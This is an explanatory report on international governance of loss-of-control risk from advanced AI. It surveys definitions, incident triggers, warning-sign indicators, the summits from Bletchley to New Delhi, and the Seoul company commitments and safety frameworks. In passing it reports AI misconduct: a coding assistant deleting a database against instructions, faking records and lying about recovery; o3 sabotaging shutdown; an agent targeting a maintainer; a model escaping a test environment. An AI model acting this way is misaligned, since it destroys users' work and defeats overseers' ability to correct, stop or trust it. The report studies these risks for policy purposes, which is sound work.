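# International governance of loss-of-control risk from advanced AI: what exists and what it has achieved

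## What loss of control means, and how to judge a rule against it

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct, contain or shut it down. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and other founders of computing raised the possibility when no machine came close to it. Governments have also taken it up since 2023. States have signed declarations that touch on it, AI companies have published pledges, several countries have opened institutes that test AI models, and lawmakers in the European Union (EU) and California have written loss of control into their rules.

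These efforts centre on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, build them, and people use them almost everywhere, so a failure that begins in one country may cause harm in another. Experts disagree about how likely a grave failure is. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to cause it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experts also disagree about what "loss of control" covers.

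### One term, several meanings

The definition of loss of control with the broadest backing comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment whose advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report reserves the term for cases in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and people could take control back only at extreme cost or not at all. A chatbot that threatens a user does not meet this definition, even if its developer did not want it to do so.

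On their account, such a scenario requires three conditions together. The system must be able to hide its behaviour from monitors, plan and act over long periods, and resist shutdown. It must also tend to use these abilities against human intentions, either because somebody directs it to or because training has given it goals its developers did not intend. And people must have put it where it can do harm. For example, a model with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

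All this describes what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control, in which the AI system itself undermines oversight. In the passive kind, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both in one definition, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption can make people lose control without any machine gaining it. Legislators have to choose which kind a rule should address, because a rule against disabling shutdown switches does not help a ministry that can no longer work without its software.

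Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, treats the matter as one of degree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, rank events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation is harm that is small and easy to stop. In 2025 an AI coding assistant wiped a live database although its instructions forbade any changes.
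- Bounded loss of control is great damage that people can contain, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and operators eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal.
- Strict loss of control is total and permanent. The example is human extinction, after which nobody remains to take control back.

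To set the boundaries, Stix and colleagues read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. For the lower boundary, they borrowed the US Department of Homeland Security's 2011 threshold for a national-level event, which was $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. All 12 scenarios lay above it, eight in the bounded range and four in the strict one. They concluded that Deviation is not really loss of control, though some cases may be early signs of something worse.

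The scheme is less precise than its dollar figure suggests. Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so the two scales cannot vary independently, and half of the estimates rest on their own rough calculations. Scenarios below the line may also be missing only because researchers rarely write about failures as minor as a deleted database. Stix and colleagues warn against treating the boundaries as exact. These objections do not undermine the practical advice from Apollo Research, which wants lawmakers to attach different duties to different degrees of loss of control because a single rule would be too strict for small failures and leave governments unprepared for large ones.

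Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a similar point about emergencies, but distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. In the first case, governments need a response plan with automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, like those that halt a stock market, and progressively stronger measures for a system that resists control. If control cannot be regained, a response plan is useless and only earlier precautions help, such as power supplies that people can physically switch off.

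### Why a rule needs a trigger that someone can see

A legal duty starts when a particular event happens, so somebody has to be able to tell that it has happened. The wiped database was not a loss of control by the standard of Bengio and colleagues, since the people in charge could take over again without great expense or difficulty. By Apollo's standard, it was a Deviation. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) says an agent loses control when it takes an action its operator hasn't authorised, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. The wiped database clearly meets that definition. The EU's code of practice for AI developers refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that phrase covers the incident.

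An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "loss of control" "poorly defined to date", and the paper observes that even a chatbot slipping past a guardrail technically qualifies. A company required to report "loss of control", without a more specific definition, might therefore have to file no reports or several a day, depending on how the term is read. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition of an incident also determines the obligations and liabilities of each firm along the supply chain.

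An auditor can apply the test in *The Missing Boundary* from records, without guessing what a model intended. But the test leaves out every attempt that a safeguard blocked, and blocked attempts may be the best early evidence a regulator could get.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined why triggers fail by drawing up criteria for deciding when an AI incident deserves international attention and applying them to ten documented incidents. They found that a trigger depends on an agreed definition, which depends on data that somebody holds. Many existing triggers require confirmed harm, but a developer that sees its model help with a weapon, or learns that the model has been stolen, may never find out what harm followed, and those who could judge the harm may never see the event that led to it. Other triggers are too vague to test. For example,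 developers have no scale for deciding what counts as "serious harm to a person's health".

Older regimes have ways around this problem. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a state must report even a single case of smallpox. EU rules on computer failures at financial firms use thresholds a firm can measure in its own systems, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption. Gomez and colleagues borrow the smallpox approach and would escalate any loss of developer control at once, even if it caused no harm. But their evidence on this risk is thin, because only one of the ten incidents fell under loss of control. In that incident, a coding agent with an unknown operator researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The incident was rated an "alert", the middle of three outcomes.

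A rule can also aim to act before anything goes wrong. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which extra safeguards, a halt or a consultation is supposed to follow, and the observable event is a test result. Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody can yet say what level of ability makes loss of control likely enough to justify mandatory measures, and that abilities may combine in ways that hide when a model crosses the threshold. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a reassuring result may only show how a model behaves during a test.

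### The warning signs proposed in February 2026

Intelligence agencies face a comparable problem with enemy attacks and handle it by deciding in advance what to look for. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) applied this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They proposed seven indicators, which are behaviours that would in theory point towards loss of control, and distinguished them from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours.

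| Warning sign | Meaning | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covert pursuit of goals its makers did not intend, while appearing to comply | Missing or invented reasoning steps |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Different conduct towards susceptible users |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people | Different answers in tests and in real use |
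| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Interference with a shutdown mechanism |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access, tools or human help beyond what is allowed | Odd network connections or permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competent pursuit of the wrong goal, learned in training | Good results in training, failure in new settings |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual decay of safe behaviour after release | Unlogged changes to the model |

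Some of these would be more useful to a regulator than others. Network connections leave logs, and shutdown tests give countable results. In experiments by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Scheming is harder to observe because, by definition, the system hides it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven signs have already appeared, though none of their eleven case studies is labelled as resource acquisition. Their warning levels run from 0 (normal operation with no signs anywhere) to 5 (control mechanisms have broken down, corrective measures fail and harm occurs at scale). They took no formal position on which level applied.

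Their own account of the wiped database suggests why that would have been awkward. They write that the assistant also created more than 4,000 fake user records to mask the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could undo it, and they find deception, self-preservation and scheming in the case. The description of level 4 ("severe") mentions three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, while that of level 2 ("medium") mentions isolated incidents in products already in use. The database case fits both levels, and Apollo would not call it loss of control at all. The scale can help officials think, but it is still too loose for legislators to base a legal duty on it.

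### Kinds of instrument, and five questions to put to them

The instruments that deal with the risk differ in legal force. A declaration, the weakest, is a political statement by governments that creates no legal duty. A voluntary commitment is a published promise by a company or a state that no court or regulator enforces as such. A technical standard is a document from a standards body that sets out agreed requirements or test methods. It binds nobody on its own, but a law or contract can give it force by referring to it. National law, or regional law such as the EU's, binds the people and firms it covers, and authorities can punish breaches. Under international law, a treaty binds the states that join it, and it normally reaches companies only through the national laws that implement it.

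This order ranks instruments only by legal force. A treaty without inspectors may change less than a standard that every large customer insists on. Working out what an instrument does requires knowing whom it binds, what triggers the duty, what the bound party must then do, who checks, and what happens after a breach.

Aircraft accident reporting has an answer to each. The 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation binds almost every state, and its Annex 13 covers accidents. National laws pass the reporting duty on to airlines. The trigger is a set of facts that people on the scene can check: someone aboard has died or been seriously injured, the aircraft has serious structural damage, or it is missing. Near-accidents also count, and US rules name several, including in-flight fires and flight control failures.

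The American operator must then notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately. Internationally, the state where the accident happened must inform the other states concerned, such as the one that registered the aircraft, and open an investigation. The investigation is meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Gomez and colleagues note that this principle also applies to near-misses. People have less reason to keep quiet if they don't expect to be punished for what they tell investigators.

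Investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits whether states keep a working safety system. An American operator that fails to report risks a civil penalty, whereas the UN agency cannot fine a state. But other governments can restrict flights by airlines from countries whose safety oversight they distrust, which costs money.

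The most troublesome differences between AI and aviation are in what triggers a rule and how compliance is checked. A crashed aircraft is hard to conceal, but the only traces of a model's misconduct may be in logs that the developer keeps. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers have the least institutional incentive to report.

### What would count as an achievement

People who call an agreement a success can mean different things. They may mean that governments agreed on wording, which the signed text is enough to prove. They may mean that somebody built an institution, which takes a budget, staff and completed work. They may also mean that companies changed their conduct or that the risk itself fell.

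Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next, because a government can sign a text and fund nothing, and a testing institute can publish good work that no developer acts on. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Those documents show only that the companies have written plans. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, which is better evidence of changed conduct. Even this does not show that a particular declaration or pledge caused the change, because a company may have acted out of fear of lawsuits or on its own judgement.

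Reduced risk is the hardest to show. Aviation authorities can count accidents per million departures and watch the rate fall over decades. A catastrophe that has never happened has no such rate. Another year without one could mean that the rules are working, or that they are doing nothing and the danger has not yet arrived.

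## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In November 2023, the British government held a two-day summit at Bletchley Park that produced the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each produced at least one text for governments to sign. These declarations are not legally binding, but they can still matter if the signatories act on them or if others build on their wording.

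The governments that met in Seoul went furthest in addressing loss of control. Their ministers described the risk in some detail and set a deadline for proposing thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. Neither summit since then has produced those proposals.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The UK convened the Bletchley meeting "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, the UK and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand added its name in October 2024. The signatories warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. They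 also saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Human oversight appears once in the declaration, in a long list of issues to address that also includes privacy and bias.

On this basis they made limited promises to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, adopt domestic policies that suited their own laws, and encourage developers to be open about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. On frontier AI, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They did not define loss of control, name any level of ability at which a developer should stop, or set any deadline except to meet again in 2024.

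On the second day, a smaller group of leaders, which did not include China, agreed a separate statement on safety testing. The same group met again by video during the Seoul summit, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford policy memo.

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the Seoul summit, which produced one main text for leaders and another for ministers. The Australian government published both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders from ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, which places innovation and inclusivity alongside safety and contains nothing about loss of control or catastrophe. They also said they aimed to link their safety institutes in a network.

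The ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed a day later, is much more specific. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples were models that get around safeguards, manipulate and deceive, or copy or adapt themselves without explicit human permission. Manipulation and deception are also among the seven warning signs that the Institute for Security and Technology proposed in 2026. The ministers wanted governments to work with developers on safeguards such as "the capacity for meaningful human oversight". But they did not say what anyone should do once a model had evaded oversight, and they did not mention shutdown.

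The United States and the UK signed both Seoul texts. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement, as the consultancy Access Partnership reported. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the Seoul list, so China's absence does not necessarily mean that it found the wording on thresholds or oversight too specific.

### Paris and New Delhi

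France renamed its event the AI Action Summit and added sessions on work, culture and innovation. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* credited Bletchley and Seoul with advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but it had no passage on loss of control or catastrophic harm. According to the Law Gazette, sixty national governments signed it, including China's, along with the EU and the African Union. The United States and the UK refused to sign.

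A British government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave the same two reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that the UK had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with. His remark fits the official explanation, since the government objected to what the declaration left out.

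The US government declined to explain why it had refused to sign the Paris statement. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who was in Paris, gathers the possible reasons. Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. Many people guessed that the administration disliked the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. The Times reported that American officials had insisted on a text that did not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. If so, they got only part of what they wanted, because the final statement did mention AI's energy use. The Law Gazette concluded that the American and British governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons".

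A year later in New Delhi, almost everyone signed. Before the declaration came out, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said "we are just trying to maximize the number" of endorsing nations and hoped for more than 80, Common Dreams reported. The state broadcaster News On AIR, in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), counted 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February. The list that the Embassy of India in Belgrade published with the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, 87 of them countries. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on the Indian information site Vikaspedia, later put the figure at 91. The embassy's list includes the United States, the UK, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

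Most of the declaration they endorsed concerns access to computing, skills, energy efficiency and the spread of useful applications. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "control" or "oversight". The closest it comes to addressing loss of control is the statement that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

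Negotiators had settled this before any leader arrived. *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), a revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February, differs from the final version only in small corrections.

The American signature surprised some observers because Michael Kratsios, who led the delegation, had just told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He added that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration is wholly voluntary. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that Kratsios also called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity", though he meant a national framework. Britain's signature is harder to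 reconcile with its refusal to sign in Paris, because the New Delhi text does not address the "harder questions" on national security either. China endorsed the declaration even though hardly any Chinese participants attended the summit, which coincided with the Chinese New Year, as *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reported.

| Text | Endorsed by | US, UK and China | Control, oversight or catastrophe | Risk thresholds |
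|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three signed | "Issues of control" and "catastrophic" harm | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US and UK signed, China did not | Models that "evade human oversight" | Proposals hoped for before Paris |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | China signed, US and UK refused | No passage on loss of control or catastrophe | None |
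| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 88 to 91 countries and organisations | All three signed | Nothing | None |

### What became of the Seoul thresholds

The ministers in Seoul wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe if nobody took precautions, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. They had the "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit nine months later.

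The ministers promised only to try to write proposals, but the press release and news coverage used firmer language. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that 27 nations "commit to work together" on the subject. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said that governments were setting "red lines on AI risk".

Their statement already named two worrying capabilities: evading human oversight and helping people outside governments obtain chemical or biological weapons. It also listed what an assessor might consider, such as a model's safeguards, its foreseeable misuses and the larger systems into which people build it. It did not set the levels of capability above which governments would expect extra safeguards. For evading oversight, such a level might have been a certain success rate in a controlled test of a model's ability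 to copy itself to another computer.

The Paris statement contained no such levels and did not report progress on them. Companies' safety frameworks were the obvious material for a discussion of thresholds, but Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that they were presented away from the summit, at meetings the participating organisations had hastily arranged in hotels. In the New Delhi Declaration, governments instead recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". France and India had both signed the Seoul statement, but the final texts of the summits they hosted left out the promise their ministers had made.

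Part of the explanation may be scientific, because Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows where to set such a level for loss of control. Even so, the governments could have published a progress report or chosen a later date, and they did neither in a summit text. Politics had also changed by the Paris summit. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and if the Times was right about American demands, a joint text on severe risks had little chance there. The companies had promised in Seoul to publish their own frameworks, which left each of them to set its own levels.

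### How a host sets the agenda

The host of each summit chooses the subject and decides whom to invite. No rule obliged France or India to put thresholds on the programme, and Velasco and colleagues found that each summit's focus had largely followed the host country's national priorities. The UK invited 28 participants, while France expected more than 90 countries.

Velasco and colleagues saw advantages in letting hosts shape the summits to their own interests. They argued that a host with this freedom will put its head of government behind the event, and that the prestige helps negotiators obtain commitments from other states and from companies. The first hosts also knew a good deal about advanced AI safety, but Velasco and colleagues, writing before the Paris summit, warned that later hosts might know less. They also worried that the series would lose its focus.

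The series also has no secretariat, a permanent office that keeps records and runs business between meetings. Climate diplomacy has one because governments first agreed a treaty that set it up, and it now organises the annual conferences. The AI summits began without such a treaty, and no official is responsible for listing what governments promised, asking them what they have done about it and putting unfinished items to the next host. The UK could carry its own work forward from Bletchley to Seoul only because it happened to help run both summits.

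In January 2025 Velasco and colleagues proposed several remedies:

- The past, present and next hosts would form a "troika" and agree a programme covering several years.
- A small permanent team would stay on from one summit to the next.
- A core track of governments, perhaps 16 members including the United States and China, would deal only with advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part. A second track would be open to many more countries and cover the public benefits of AI.
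- Technical and ministerial meetings between summits would check progress on earlier commitments.

Little of this has happened. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, report that the series still has informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Hosts are now known through 2028, which is some progress on planning. Even so, Switzerland's turn became certain only in New Delhi, and Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* complains that nobody has laid down an open procedure for choosing the next country. (The initiative brings together companies and civil society groups concerned with rights online.)

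A secretariat would have drawbacks. Governments might lose interest in hosting a summit that they could not shape, and if an existing organisation housed the office, some states might not trust it. China, for instance, does not belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries that runs the secretariat of another AI partnership. Velasco and colleagues also thought that sustained political will mattered more than any particular structure. A permanent office could have recorded in February 2025 that the threshold proposals were due, but it could not have made the Trump administration want them.

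### Did the summits push safety aside?

People who regret the change and people who wanted it describe it similarly. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in Paris "discussions of risk were not so much deprioritised as excised". He recalled that a speaker in the opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and that the organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, likewise complained that the report had ended up in one of many side events, although some 30 governments had backed it. Both men advocate work on these risks. But Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said approvingly that Vance had used the Paris summit to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

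The summits' focus had already begun to widen beyond safety by the Seoul summit, where leaders put innovation and inclusivity on a level with safety. *The AI Summit Series*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a scope that widened across the first three summits. Seoul's ministers still added to the Bletchley wording on control, but the governments in Paris and New Delhi dropped it.

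Organisers and supporters of the later summits reply that a narrow agenda kept most of the world out. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, presents the first summit in the Global South as a move from aspirational declarations to implementation and inclusion. Countries without an AI industry have good reasons to want a say, since frontier models reach them anyway and Bletchley hardly dealt with some of the harms they face. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes a workshop where participants from five regions asked for attention to biometric surveillance, the taking of data without consent, and data centres' use of energy and water. It also credits the New Delhi summit with involving organisations from poorer countries in a way that earlier summits had not.

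The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. For loss of control, however, the essential signatures are those of the few states where companies build frontier models, and the United States and China had both already accepted the Bletchley text, which refers to control and catastrophe. The dozens of governments that joined later signed documents that do not address loss of control. A wider agenda could have included passive loss of control through over-reliance on AI, which is a danger for every country that adopts the technology. The New Delhi text encourages adoption but does not mention this danger.

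The summits are also no longer the only forum with broad participation. The first United Nations dialogue on AI governance drew participants from more than 170 countries to Geneva in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). A better argument for the New Delhi summit is that the United States and China again endorsed the same summit text, which a later host could build on. No host has yet tested whether they would still sign if oversight or thresholds were put back in.

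Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to address extreme risks at summits that also covered growth, inclusion and present-day harms, because he thought such summits would at best produce watered-down results on all of them. He wanted separate channels for safety and security, starting with British and American testing of frontier models, and argued that the United States would accept a narrow effort more readily than broad regulation. Velasco and colleagues proposed keeping extreme risks on the summit agenda, but on a separate track, so that they would still have the attention of heads of government. This would require a host, or a group of hosts, willing to set aside that track.

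### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the summit, as ICTjournal reported in *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, Swissinfo reported from New Delhi. The Emirates has also announced that it will co-host the 2027 summit, which the Global Network Initiative describes as unconfirmed.

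The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress and to foster "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is back in the official language, but the wording could cover almost anything. In February the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said that Geneva would concentrate on international law and commonly accepted rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The outline that the government published in August doesn't mention international law, frontier models or loss of control, but officials designed it to leave room for new developments.

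Swiss officials have also told civil society groups that they want to give the series more continuity. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), a report on consultations in Switzerland, found "clear frustration" with summits that produce principles but no implementation. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop asked for a public register giving each commitment a named owner and a deadline, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. The non-profit Partnership on AI, in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, has promised to track past and future summit commitments itself. The August outline includes a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" but no official register.

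## What the companies have promised

In Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to write their own risk thresholds. The governments that met there had also planned to write thresholds but never did. Unlike the governments' declarations, the Commitments state what should happen when a model becomes too dangerous, including, as a last resort, that the companies would not build it.

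Several of the largest signatories have since made that promise depend on what their competitors do. Yet in 2026 two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, delayed training new models. OpenAI did so after one of its models escaped from a test environment.

### The Seoul commitments

Each company that signed agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to describe its mitigations, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run a copy. It must also say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the threshold.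 Otherwise, according to the text as quoted by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability of a model to switch off its own monitoring. If a new model does this in a test, the company must find safeguards to bring the risk back down, and shelve the model if none work.

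The company decides almost everything in this procedure. It picks the threshold, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and it runs or commissions the tests. It has to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in the assessment. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, if they publish their reasons.

The first sixteen companies to join were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024) described them as leading the field, although Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. By February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit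 2024* (2024), the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had brought the total to 20. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models compete with the best from China, were not on the list.

All the companies that signed the Seoul text promised to publish a safety framework in time for the Paris summit in February 2025. METR found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies with the same elements, so they only had to keep them. Google DeepMind's was four days old when the Seoul summit opened. The Seoul text therefore cannot be why those three companies wrote theirs, and its drafters probably took much of it from those frameworks.

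The pledge more plausibly changed what other companies did. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their first frameworks or drafts in the days around the Paris deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, also lists one from Samsung that covers AI running on Samsung devices. But some signatories still hadn't published full frameworks long after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, reports that Z.ai had no published framework in June 2026, and its reviewers were still urging Mistral to publish a full one. The Seoul commitments include no penalties for missing the deadline.

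### Where three companies draw the line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay particular attention to models that can do AI research. A model that builds better versions of itself without human guidance (recursive self-improvement) could advance faster than people can check it. Automated AI research is therefore an early warning that people could lose control, although a model could excel at research and still accept correction.

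| Framework | Ability that matters for control | What is supposed to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Fully automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large teams of top researchers; having enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage | A published report arguing that the risk is low; a delay, if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and cannot make that argument |
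| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High": as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer. "Critical": fully automated AI research | Strong security at "High"; a halt to development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Automating the work of a team of AI researchers; enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control | A review of the safety case before release and before large-scale internal use; automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning |

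Google DeepMind comes closest to naming loss of control. Its threshold for stealth requires precautions whenever the company cannot rule out the danger, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Google employees decide whether the danger can be ruled out, and the framework describes this part as exploratory.

One sign that a model has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level is that the company can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024, and can keep this up for several months. An auditor with access to the company's records could test that, but by the time anyone had measured several months of such progress, the models that the company wanted to be careful about would already exist. OpenAI therefore also gives an earlier sign, an AI agent that is better than human research scientists, but this is harder to measure.

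Anthropic's wording, by contrast, is loose enough that reasonable people could disagree about whether a dramatic acceleration of research has occurred. In June 2026 the company said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and that its engineers merged eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, Quartz (2026) reported. In an internal survey of 130 employees that March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and staff may misjudge their own output. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

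Each company can point to cases in which its framework changed how it released a model. Anthropic, for example, added stronger protections against help with biological and chemical weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could have avoided this burden, but its own policy called for the protections. However, there is no public case of a company shelving a model because it had crossed a loss-of-control threshold.

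### How the promise to stop became conditional

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 replaced this with a weaker commitment to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment applies only for as long as Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, so if it has no lead, it may proceed without such an argument.

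Anthropic said it made the change because tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a line, governments had been slow to act, and one company could hardly achieve the strictest levels of security by itself. In June 2026 it argued, according to Quartz, that a pause by one company would change who led the field without bringing about the wider deliberation needed. It said a credible slowdown would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

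The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The revision also moved a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own from the tracked risks to a list of research topics, which have no thresholds. OpenAI said such risks needed more study before it could measure them or explain how they would cause severe harm.

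The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines, and that some cited their competitors. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the companies' system of voluntary promises is breaking down while governments still have nothing lasting to replace it.

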